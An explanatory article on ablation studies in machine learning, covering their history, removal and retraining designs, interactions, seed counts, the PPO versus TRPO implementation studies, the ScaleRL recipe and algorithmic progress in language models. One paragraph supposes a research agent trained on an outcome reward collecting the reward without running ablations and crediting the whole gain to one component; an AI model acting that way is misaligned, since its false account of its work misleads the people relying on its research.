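# Ablation studies in machine learning: what they establish and whether rewards can require them

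## What an ablation study measures

In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace parts of a machine learning system, run it again, and compare the scores to find out which parts produced the system's results. Each removal or replacement, together with the measurement that follows, is called an ablation.

Researchers need ablation studies because they often change several things at once. A new image classifier might combine a new architecture, a new loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and a new way of cleaning the data, and score ten points higher than the older system. All three changes may have helped, or one may have produced the entire gain. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that without ablations a paper cannot distinguish a new idea from a repackaged old one. His example is a gain that comes mostly from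 a well-tuned baseline and owes little to the novel component.

In an ablation study, a component is any part a researcher can switch off or swap, such as a layer, a loss term, a data filter, a training setting or an edit to the code. In *AutoAblation*, a paper on software for running ablations in parallel, Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues (2021) count any design choice as a candidate for ablation. The baseline is the system without any of the changes under study, and the full system has all of them. An attribution is a claim about how much of the improvement from baseline to full system each component caused.

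### From brain lesions to speech recognisers

The word "ablation" comes from biology. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) defines it as the selective removal or destruction of tissue to learn what the tissue does. Researchers have practised it for over two hundred years. If an animal loses some behaviour after damage to a region of its brain, neuroscientists infer that the region is involved in that behaviour.

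Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computer programs in *A Tutorial on Speech Understanding Systems* (1975). As *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) summarizes his reasoning, the builders of a system often do not know what each part contributes, even when they built every part themselves. One example from the time is Hearsay, a speech program that Reddy, Erman and colleagues presented in *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (1973). It had separate modules for the sounds of speech, syntax and meaning, which communicated through a shared store of data. Either the syntax module or the meaning module might correct a misheard word. Running the program without one of them would show how many words that module corrected, which could not be learned from reading the code.

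Newell said that ablation requires a system that keeps working, at a lower level, when a part is missing, which engineers call graceful degradation. If a program crashes without its syntax module, its score falls to zero, but the score is uninformative because removing any other part the program needs to run would give the same result. The condition still applies to neural networks, where deleting the output layer teaches researchers little.

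A year later, Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, tested every combination of four design choices in a speech system instead of removing parts one at a time. The choices included whether to work outward from promising "islands" in the middle of an utterance or process it from one end, and whether to use context when setting priorities. Each choice had two options, so he ran sixteen combinations, each on 60 simulated utterances. This let him report how the choices interacted as well as what each one did. Few later ablation studies are this complete because of the cost, discussed below.

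The meaning of "ablation" has also broadened. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* observes that deep learning researchers apply the word to a wide range of experiments that aim to demonstrate an improvement. A table headed "Ablations" may therefore report any of several experimental designs, and it helps to know which one.

### Removing, replacing and adding

In the classic design, the researcher removes one component from the full system and runs what is left. The component's leave-one-out effect is the full system's score minus the score without that component. Sheikholeslami and colleagues think this design is perhaps the most common form of ablation.

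Addition starts from the other end. The add-one effect is the score of the baseline plus one component, minus the baseline's score. A cumulative table also starts from the baseline, but it keeps each component in place as the next one arrives, and it credits each with the step it brings. (Names vary between papers. Krishnamachari uses "add-one-in" for the cumulative design.)

Replacement means swapping a component for a simpler or more standard counterpart. A researcher might replace a learned scheduler with a first-in-first-out one, or a custom loss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Krishnamachari considers this the most rigorous design when a natural counterpart exists. Replacement can also be used when a system fails Newell's condition, because a program that cannot run without a scheduler can usually run with a very simple one.

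Removing a component always amounts to replacing it with something else, and an ablation measures the component's effect relative to that replacement. Deleting a layer, for example, also makes the network smaller, so some of the drop in score may come from the lost size rather than the layer's design. Substituting a plain layer with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would hold the size fixed and isolate the design. Similarly, deleting a data filter enlarges the training set, and deleting one term of a loss gives the remaining terms more relative weight.

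### Retraining without a part, and switching it off

There are two quite different experiments that go by the name of ablation, and they can give opposite answers about the same component.

In one kind of ablation, the researcher retrains the system from scratch without the component. Sheikholeslami and colleagues define an ablation study as a set of configurations, written C(M, {m}), where each configuration means training model M without the components listed in {m}. For example, if M has a convolution layer c1, a pooling layer p1, a second convolution layer c2 and a final dense layer d1, then C(M, {c1, p1}) means training a network with only c2 and d1. Each configuration requires its own training run.

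In the second kind of ablation study, the researcher disables part of a trained model and observes how its behaviour changes. This is closer to what a surgeon does. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) borrowed the method from neuroscience to examine how trained networks organise what they have learned. It is now a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

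"Disable" can also mean several things here. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists four common methods: set the part's activations (the numbers it passes on) to zero, set them to their average over many inputs, add random noise to them, or replace them with the values the part produced on a different input. Zeroing is the obvious option but somewhat risky, because the later layers trained on the range of values the part normally sends, and zero may lie well outside it. The model may then fail because the value is unfamiliar, even though it could have managed without the part's information. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes this criticism and calls the results of zeroing noisy.

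A deeper limit is that lesion reasoning works best when each part does one job, as with the hypothetical "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that the shift to distributed representations, in which many neurons together represent each thing, changes what an ablation can reveal about a part's function. If a hundred neurons redundantly carry the same information, disabling any one may change nothing.

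Retraining without a component shows whether a system built without it would have done as well. Switching the component off in a trained model shows whether that particular model relies on it to produce its outputs. If a network relies heavily on its fifth layer, switching that layer off might ruin its performance. Yet a network trained without a fifth layer might spread the same work over the other layers and score just as high, in which case the retraining effect is zero. A data filter or an extra loss term acts only during training, so there is nothing to switch off afterwards, but retraining without it may lower the score by many points.

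To find out where an improvement came from, researchers need to retrain the system without the component if that component affects training. This takes far more computation than removing the component from a trained system. If a component acts only when the system is in use, as a search procedure wrapped around a finished model does, researchers can remove it and run the system again without retraining.

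### Three components and eight scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of design matters. Suppose a classifier answers 60 percent of its test questions correctly, and a team makes three changes. A is a filter that throws out training examples with wrong labels. B is a loss function that reacts less strongly to wrong labels. C is a longer training schedule. The full system scores 70. With three components there are eight possible systems, and suppose the team trains all of them, with these (made-up) scores:

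| Components present | Score |
|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 60 |
| A | 66 |
| B | 66 |
| C | 60 |
| A and B | 67 |
| A and C | 69 |
| B and C | 67 |
| A, B and C (full system) | 70 |

The total gain is 10 points. How much of it belongs to each component?

The bottom of the table gives the leave-one-out effects. Removing A lowers the score from 70 to 67, so A's effect is 3. Removing B lowers it to 69, an effect of 1, and removing C lowers it to 67, an effect of 3. The top of the table gives the add-one effects. Adding A alone raises the score from 60 to 66, an effect of 6. Adding B alone also raises it by 6, and adding C alone doesn't change it.

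| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 12 |

Neither column sums to 10, and the two columns rank the components differently, even though there is no noise and nobody has made a mistake. B is joint first by one measure and last by the other, while C is useless by one and joint first by the other.

The cause is interaction, which means that the effect of one component depends on which others are present. A and B each add 6 points alone, but together they add 7 rather than 12, an interaction of −5. Their effects overlap, as one might expect of two defences against the same bad labels. A and C add 6 and 0 alone but 9 together, an interaction of +3, perhaps because longer training helps only once the labels are clean. B and C have an interaction of +1. The separate effects sum to 12 and the three pairwise interactions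 to −1, which predicts a gain of 11 for the full system. The actual gain is 10, so there is a further interaction of −1 that appears only when all three components are present.

These terms explain why the sums differ. The true gain counts every interaction once, giving 12 − 1 − 1 = 10. The add-one effects sum to 12 because each component is added alone, which leaves out the interactions. Removing A takes away its own 6 points and every interaction it takes part in, so its leave-one-out effect is 6 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 3. The sum of the leave-one-out effects therefore counts each pairwise term twice and the three-way term three times, giving 12 + 2 × (−1) + 3 × (−1) = 7. The two columns are guaranteed to agree for every component only when all the interactions are zero.

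Each column still correctly answers a practical question. A team that wants to simplify the full system should drop B, which lowers the score by only one point. A team that can add only one change to the baseline should pick A or B, not C. Reading one column as the answer to the other question can lead to errors. Dropping both A and B leaves C alone, at 60, and removes the whole gain, not just the 3 + 1 = 4 points one might estimate from the leave-one-out column. The estimate is too low because A and B overlap, so each compensates for the other when only one is removed.

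A cumulative table seems to repair at least the arithmetic, because its steps always sum to the total gain. But the credits then depend on the order in which the authors happened to add the components. There are six possible orders:

| Order of addition | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 6 | 1 |
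| C, A, B | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A is worth anything from 1 point to 9. Whichever component comes first receives its add-one effect, and whichever comes last receives its leave-one-out effect, so a cumulative table is really a mixture of the two measures, with the mixture set by the order. Authors who wanted A to look important could add C first and A second, and every number they printed would be true. (Averaging a component's credit over all the orders gives its Shapley value, which at least does not depend on anyone's choice of order.)

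Running all eight systems exposes all of this, whereas experiments that vary one factor at a time cannot detect interactions, as Krishnamachari points out. But the number of systems doubles with every added component. Ten components require 1,024 runs, compared with eleven for a leave-one-out study. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023), in *ABLATOR*, report what they describe as the largest ablation experiment to date for Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on tabular data, with 2,337 trained models over 11 datasets. They varied six architectural components and eleven hyperparameters (settings that the researcher fixes before training), along with the preprocessing of the data. With only two values each, those seventeen factors alone would give 131,072 combinations per dataset, so even a study this large tests only a small fraction of them.

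### Noise and the number of seeds

The example treated each score as exact. In practice, training the same system twice gives two different scores, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A seed is the number that fixes those choices, and repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a score is luck. (Fixing the seed does not quite fix the result. Parallel hardware can add up numbers in a different order each time, and small differences grow.)

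Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a component is truly worth 0.5 points. How many seeds does it take to see it? The average of n runs has a standard error, the typical distance between the average and the true value, of 0.5/√n. An ablation compares two such averages, one for each arm of the experiment (with the component and without it), and if the runs are independent the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2:

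standard error of the difference = √2 × 0.5/√n ≈ 0.71/√n

For an effect of 0.5 to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error has to be 0.25. That requires eight seeds per arm, or sixteen training runs to check one component.

Eight seeds is on the low side. The measured effect will scatter around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, so about half the time it will fall below the threshold of two standard errors, and the researcher will lack convincing evidence that the component works even though it does. Krishnamachari gives a formula for the number of seeds needed to detect a real effect 80 percent of the time, roughly 8/(Δ/s)², where Δ is the effect and s is the standard deviation of the difference between a pair of runs. Here s is about 0.71, so the formula gives about 16 seeds per arm. Pairing can reduce this number, because some of the random variation cancels in the difference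 if both arms share the same random data order. Giving both arms the same seed may not ensure this, because a system with one layer fewer draws fewer random numbers, and its later draws no longer match those of the full system.

Interactions are even harder to measure. The overlap between A and B combines four scores, while a simple effect combines two, so the overlap has twice the variance and takes twice as many seeds to measure as a simple effect of the same size. In the example, with one run per system, the overlap of 5 points would be easy to detect. The three-way term of −1 combines all eight scores, so it would have a standard error of about 1.4 and would be indistinguishable from noise.

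A large test set does not account for variation between training runs. Ten thousand test questions can measure one trained model's score precisely, but they all test the result of a single training run, and another seed may give a model that scores half a point higher. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for the error of counting those questions as independent evidence. He also advises running ablations with the same seeds and statistics as the main result, and correcting for the number of comparisons. If twenty components have no effect, on average one will still pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

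### What a clean ablation supports

If a team retrains a system with and without a component, holds everything else fixed, and uses enough seeds, the result is good evidence for a causal claim, because the team itself controlled the only thing that changed. The claim is about that system with that data, scale and tuning, and the component's effect may differ if any of these changes.

Tuning is the easiest factor to overlook. If the team chose its learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes) for the full system, that rate may not suit the system without the component. Some of the measured effect may then come from a bad setting, and searching for a better one might recover part of the lost performance. Ablations with and without retuning are both legitimate, but they measure different things, so a paper should make clear which it reports.

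The ablation does not show that the component would help elsewhere. Krishnamachari makes this point and adds that a clean ablation also leaves open whether the components are independent and whether any more could be removed without harm. The example supports the last point too, since every leave-one-out effect was positive, but B added only one point once A and C were in place and might add none on a slightly different dataset.

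An ablation study also does not show why the component works. The eight scores fit the explanation that A and B are two defences against bad labels, but they would look the same if A helped because the filter happened to remove the hardest questions, and B helped because it discouraged overconfident answers. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would need another experiment, such as one where the filter removes the same number of examples at random.

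These limits matter for research agents, which are language models that propose, code and run experiments with tools. A developer can train such an agent with an outcome reward, a training signal computed only from the agent's final score. An agent that made the three changes in the example would receive the reward for a score of 70, even if it ran no ablations and credited the whole gain to B. An attribution reward, which would depend on whether the agent's attribution is correct, could in principle penalise that claim. But its designer would first have to decide the correct credit for B, and the eight scores support values of 1, 6 and 7.

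## Reinforcement learning: gains traced to implementation details and training recipes

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as for walking further or solving a mathematics problem. Building one takes dozens of small programming decisions, and papers often discuss only the main one. Two teams have checked at length which decisions produced the gains. One found that the lead of PPO, a famous algorithm, came mostly from details in its code. The other assembled a recipe for training language models and then undid its choices one at a time.

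### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

A policy is the network that chooses actions by giving each possible action a probability. The algorithm runs the current policy, then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average action in the same situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But the estimates come from the experience of the policy before the update, so they are reliable only for policies close to it.

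Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, sets an explicit limit on how far the policy may move. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. TRPO solves this problem at each update:

maximise the average of ρ × advantage, subject to KL(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and δ sets the size of the "trust region" around the old policy. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation.

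Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, drops the constraint and builds a limit into the objective:

maximise the average of min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy. The objective rises until the action's probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat. PPO was simpler than TRPO and scored higher. According to *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), most researchers believed that clipping explained the higher scores.

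### Nine changes that came with the code

Engstrom's team compared the standard PPO code, which OpenAI had released, with the published description. They found nine other changes that TRPO lacked and that the PPO paper barely described or left out:

- **Value clipping.** PPO trains a second network to predict future reward. The code limits how far its predictions can move in one update.
- **Reward scaling.** The code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running, discounted sum of rewards.
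- **Initial weights.** The networks start from a special ("orthogonal") set of random weights, with a different scale for each layer.
- **Learning-rate annealing.** On some tasks, the learning rate shrinks as training goes on.
- **Smaller changes.** The code also clips rewards, clips and normalises observations, limits the size of gradients, and uses the hyperbolic tangent as the function between layers.

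Any of these can go into another algorithm with little adaptation, so none of them is specific to PPO.

The team had the resources to test every combination of only the first four changes. They ran the resulting sixteen versions of PPO on two simulated robots, Walker2d (a pair of legs) and Humanoid. After finding the best learning rate for each version, they compared the versions using five random seeds at those rates. Reward scaling, initial weights and annealing each had a large effect, unlike value clipping, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

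### Crossing the algorithm with the code

These sixteen versions were all PPO, so they could not show whether TRPO would have gained as much from the same changes. To find out, Engstrom and colleagues used a crossed design, which tests every combination of two or more factors, as Paxton had done with his speech system. One factor was the algorithm and the other was the whole bundle of code-level changes. PPO-M is PPO without the bundle, and TRPO+ is TRPO with it. The scores are average rewards over at least 80 trained agents:

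| Task | TRPO | TRPO+ | PPO-M | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison takes only the TRPO and PPO columns, which differ in both factors. With all four columns, subtraction gives the effect of each factor at both settings of the other:

| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Bundle added to TRPO | Bundle added to PPO-M | Algorithm, without bundle | Algorithm, with bundle |
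|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | +259 | +557 | −56 | +242 |
| Hopper | 470 | +423 | +371 | +99 | +47 |
| Humanoid | 220 | +444 | +132 | +88 | −224 |

The effect is clearest on Hopper, where the bundle adds about 400 points to either algorithm and switching algorithms adds under 100. On Walker2d, PPO without the bundle scores 56 points below TRPO, a difference within the noise. Averaged over the two algorithms, the bundle accounts for 408 points of PPO's 501-point lead on Walker2d and 397 of its 470-point lead on Hopper. On Humanoid, the average is 288 points, which exceeds PPO's lead because TRPO with the bundle beats PPO.

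The team's main conclusion, that the code-level changes produced most of PPO's gain, holds up well on these numbers. They went further and wrote that the choice of algorithm seemed to have no significant effect on any task once the code was held fixed. Their own intervals contradict this. On Humanoid, the 95 percent interval is 785 to 827 for PPO and 979 to 1,083 for TRPO+, and on Walker2d the two intervals are also separate, this time with PPO ahead. The algorithm does matter on those tasks, but which one is better depends on the task. (Their summary measure of the algorithm's effect uses the largest absolute difference, so it hides the change of sign.)

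Engstrom's team also tested PPO without clipping, after searching for the set of code-level changes that worked best for that version. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Removing clipping lowered PPO's score by 425 points on Walker2d, but any difference on the other two tasks was too small to separate from noise.

From this result alone, a researcher could conclude that high scores on Hopper and Humanoid do not require clipping, but could not identify the source of PPO's lead. The lead might come from the code-level changes or from another feature of PPO, such as taking many small gradient steps where TRPO takes one constrained step. Clipping might also have helped, and annealing might have made up for its removal. The TRPO+ column addresses the source of the lead, since TRPO gains 423 points on Hopper from the code-level changes without using PPO's objective.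 The PPO-M column shows how much PPO's objective adds without those changes.

Engstrom and colleagues also examined why clipping might have so little effect. At the start of every update the new policy equals the old one, so every ρ is exactly 1 and the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. If that step moves ρ past the limit, the clipped objective is flat there and does not pull it back. On Humanoid, they measured ratios that regularly exceeded 1 + ε in both versions of PPO. The KL divergence between successive policies stayed small, but it rose through training in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell. The supposedly minor details therefore affected how far the policy moved in each update, which clipping was meant to control.

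### A search over 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues built a single program with more than 50 implementation choices that could be varied, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, 2020). Even with two options each, 50 choices would give about 10^15 combinations, so they could test only a sample.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning? A Large-Scale Empirical Study* sorted implementation choices into eight groups, putting together those expected to interact, such as everything about network architecture. Within each group, it sampled all the choices at random, together with the learning rate, and left everything else at settings close to PPO's defaults. Sampling everything at random was impractical because a few bad settings are enough to stop an agent learning, and with 50 random choices nearly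 every agent has some. Varying one choice at a time would have missed interactions, such as the one between learning rate and batch size. For each option, the study reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a user would get from the best of 20 random tries at the other choices in the group.

Several of their choices match changes on Engstrom's list:

| Change | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
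|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | Not among the changes PPO needed | Lowered scores at every threshold |
| Learning-rate annealing | Needed for the top scores | Very small gains, except 15% on one task |
| Initial weights | Needed for the top scores | Smaller weights in the policy's last layer added 66% on Humanoid; the general scheme mattered little |
| Normalising observations | Not tested separately | Crucial on four of five tasks |
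| Hyperbolic tangent | Not tested separately | Best of the functions tried |
| Limiting gradients | Not tested separately | Small gain |
| Clipping observations | Not tested separately | Little evidence of benefit |

The broad finding still holds, since implementation details again had large effects. Andrychowicz's team were most surprised by the effect of the initial policy, which papers rarely mention. The two studies disagree about annealing, though, and about normalising the value network's targets, which is closely related to reward scaling. On Walker2d, this normalisation hurt performance in Andrychowicz's experiments, while a form of it had helped in Engstrom's. Andrychowicz's team suggest that an interaction with value clipping, which they had switched off, might explain the difference.

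They also found more merit in PPO's objective, which beat the alternatives on four of the five robots and tied for best on the fifth. This does not quite contradict the earlier finding, because TRPO was not among the alternatives. The settings were close to PPO's defaults, which may also have favoured PPO, although it still did best on the two hardest tasks, which the original PPO paper had not used for tuning.

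Later authors have largely accepted the older result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes from the 2020 studies that "the implementation is part of the algorithm", but it does not replicate their experiments.

### ScaleRL: undoing one choice at a time

Researchers now use descendants of PPO to train language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that group of solutions. A run can take many thousands of GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for an hour), which rules out training 80 copies of each variant.

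Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying such runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They first tried changes to a baseline in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and kept the best option for each choice. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, consists of eight existing techniques. They then changed one choice at a time in the full recipe and retrained for 16,000 GPU-hours per run, which is more than eight days on the 80 processors they used.

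| Choice in ScaleRL | Replacement in the leave-one-out run |
|---|---|
| Generate and train in a continuous stream (PipelineRL) | Alternate between generating and training |
| CISPO loss, which caps a token's weight but still learns from it | DAPO loss, which clips as PPO does |
| High-precision (FP32) arithmetic in the output layer | Ordinary precision |
| Average the loss over all tokens written for a problem | Average within each solution first |
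| Normalise advantages across the batch | Normalise them within each problem |
| Drop problems where every solution got the same reward | Keep them |
| Cut long reasoning short with a fixed phrase | Penalise long solutions |

The eighth technique removes problems that the model already solves at least 90 percent of the time. Khatri and colleagues write that the leave-one-out runs validated every component, but the caption to their plot of those runs lists only the seven replacements above.

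### Separating the ceiling from the speed

A gain at a fixed budget can mean two different things. The change may let the model reach a higher score eventually, or it may only bring it to the same score sooner. To tell these apart, Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate R as a function of compute C:

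R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, since the fraction is then 1/2. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A reflects changes in final performance, while B and C_mid reflect changes in speed.

In their ScaleRL run with the usual batch of 768 solutions, the ceiling is 0.610, the midpoint is 2,542 GPU-hours and B is 1.92. With a batch of 2,048, the ceiling is 0.645, the midpoint is 10,909 GPU-hours and B is 1.70. By the formula, at 4,000 GPU-hours the small batch has made 70 percent of its eventual gain and the large batch only 15 percent. A comparison at that point would favor the small batch, even though its ceiling is lower.

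To set a margin of error for the leave-one-out comparison, the team ran the full recipe three times. The fitted ceiling, A, varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they chose a margin of 0.02. The ceilings of the leave-one-out runs all fell within it. The team then fixed A at the average of all the runs, fitted the curves again, and compared only B. The full recipe was the fastest, with a B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for the run with the DAPO loss, for example. If the midpoints were equal, the DAPO run would need about 16 percent more compute than the full recipe to make 90 percent of its gain.

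The ScaleRL researchers also tested the curves as forecasts by fitting them to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and comparing the predictions with the rest of the run. The predictions were close, but the test was easier than doubling the compute suggests, because with ScaleRL's reported values a run has made 90 percent of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 percent by 16,000. The choice of curve matters more. On a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a power law fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, while the S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, near where the run levelled off.

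### Why keep parts that seem to add nothing?

The results for high-precision arithmetic look contradictory. The processors that generate solutions and those that train the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the error enters the ratio ρ. Adding high-precision arithmetic to the baseline to fix this raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, the same ceiling as the full recipe. Its add-one effect therefore equals the entire gain, but its leave-one-out effect on the ceiling is too small to detect. Similarly, adding the CISPO loss to the baseline raised the ceiling substantially, but removing it from ScaleRL barely lowered the ceiling.

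Overlapping components produce this pattern, as the two defences against bad labels did in the earlier invented example. Khatri and colleagues note that the precision fix helps most with DAPO-type losses, which suffer from the numerical errors, so a switch to CISPO may remove much of the need for it. The budgets could also explain part of the contrast. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling of 0.52 is extrapolated from a short run.

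The team considered leaving such choices at their defaults but decided against it, arguing that a component that is redundant in one setting may prevent a failure in another. The precision fix, for example, did help when they repeated the leave-one-out run on a larger model. CISPO also needs less tuning than DAPO, because it gave much the same results for clipping limits of 4, 5 and 8, whereas DAPO's ceiling shifts with the exact limit. These are good engineering reasons, but they rest on the extra experiments. The main leave-one-out runs alone would support a simpler, slightly slower recipe.

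The ambiguity persists in 2026. In their ICLR slides from that year, Khatri and colleagues list the loss and the precision fix as choices that raise the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which adopts the same curve "as a reading device rather than a universal law", places loss design and precision among the choices that mainly affect speed. The slides match the runs that started from the baseline, while the primer's classification matches the leave-one-out runs. The team's paper also describes the streaming setup inconsistently, as mainly improving speed in the abstract and as raising the ceiling in an appendix.

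### What the two designs could not show

Engstrom's crossed design tests the code-level changes as one bundle, so it can't show which of them helped TRPO. The bundle also differed between the two algorithms. PPO used the settings in OpenAI's code, while TRPO+ used changes chosen by a search, plus a trust region whose size could change during training, to stand in for learning-rate annealing. On Humanoid, the search also gave TRPO+ a different setting for estimating advantages. Some of its 224-point lead over PPO there may therefore come from better tuning. The experiments used only simulated robots and small networks, so they don't show whether the proportions would be similar elsewhere.

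Khatri's leave-one-out runs have nearly the opposite weakness. They test each component separately but never remove two at once, so they cannot show whether the components' effects overlap. They could also miss small effects that add up. If each of the seven choices added 0.015 to the ceiling, each effect would fall inside the margin of error, though together they could add 0.1. The conclusion about speed has no proper margin of error because the team found it difficult to estimate one for B. Some of the smaller differences in B could therefore be noise.

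One more run, with both the DAPO loss and ordinary precision, would have tested the most likely overlap between two techniques and taken 16,000 GPU-hours. Testing every pair of the eight techniques would take 28 runs and 448,000 GPU-hours, about as many as the whole study used.

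## Language models: gains that change with scale

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, can take far more compute than the ScaleRL runs did, so researchers often run ablations on small models and hope the results carry over to larger ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that small-model results did not carry over for the switch to Transformers, one of the largest improvements in the field's history. They estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by roughly a factor of ten for small models and by a factor of more than a thousand for models at the scale of 2023.

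### The 22,000-fold estimate

In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that the methods of 2023 needed 1/22,000 of the computation that the methods of 2012 needed to reach the same performance. The analysis did not show which inventions produced this gain.

Efficiency here means how much less compute a method needs to reach the same loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and researchers count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. If an old method needs C FLOPs to reach some loss and a new one needs only C/f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. For example, a method that needs 2 × 10^16 FLOPs where the old one needed 6 × 10^16 has a gain of 3.

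To find the sources of the total, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time, usually with an older alternative. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise activations before each block of a layer (pre-norm) | Normalise them after it (post-norm) | 1.87 |
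| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains also did not multiply. The team built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the individual gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Each individual swap measures a leave-one-out effect, and combining these effects counts a shared benefit more than once, as in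 the invented three-component example.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Switching completely from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 2,800 unexplained.

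Three other improvements were hard to test at this size, so the team took rough estimates from other papers. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total gain to a factor of 76, still 290 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

### Two lines with different slopes

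All these measurements came from one small scale, and the missing factor might appear only at larger ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. For each family they took the best loss at each level of compute and fitted this curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. Taking logarithms gives

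log(loss − 1.9) = log A − α × log C

which is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal distance between two lines is the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

The fitted values were α = 0.067 and A = 39.7 for the LSTM, and α = 0.089 and A = 74.9 for the Retro Transformer. To find the gain at a given Transformer budget C, set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute. The ratio of the two budgets is then

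gain ≈ 7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^0.328

| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5, although neither method changes. Only the first row is close to anything the team measured.

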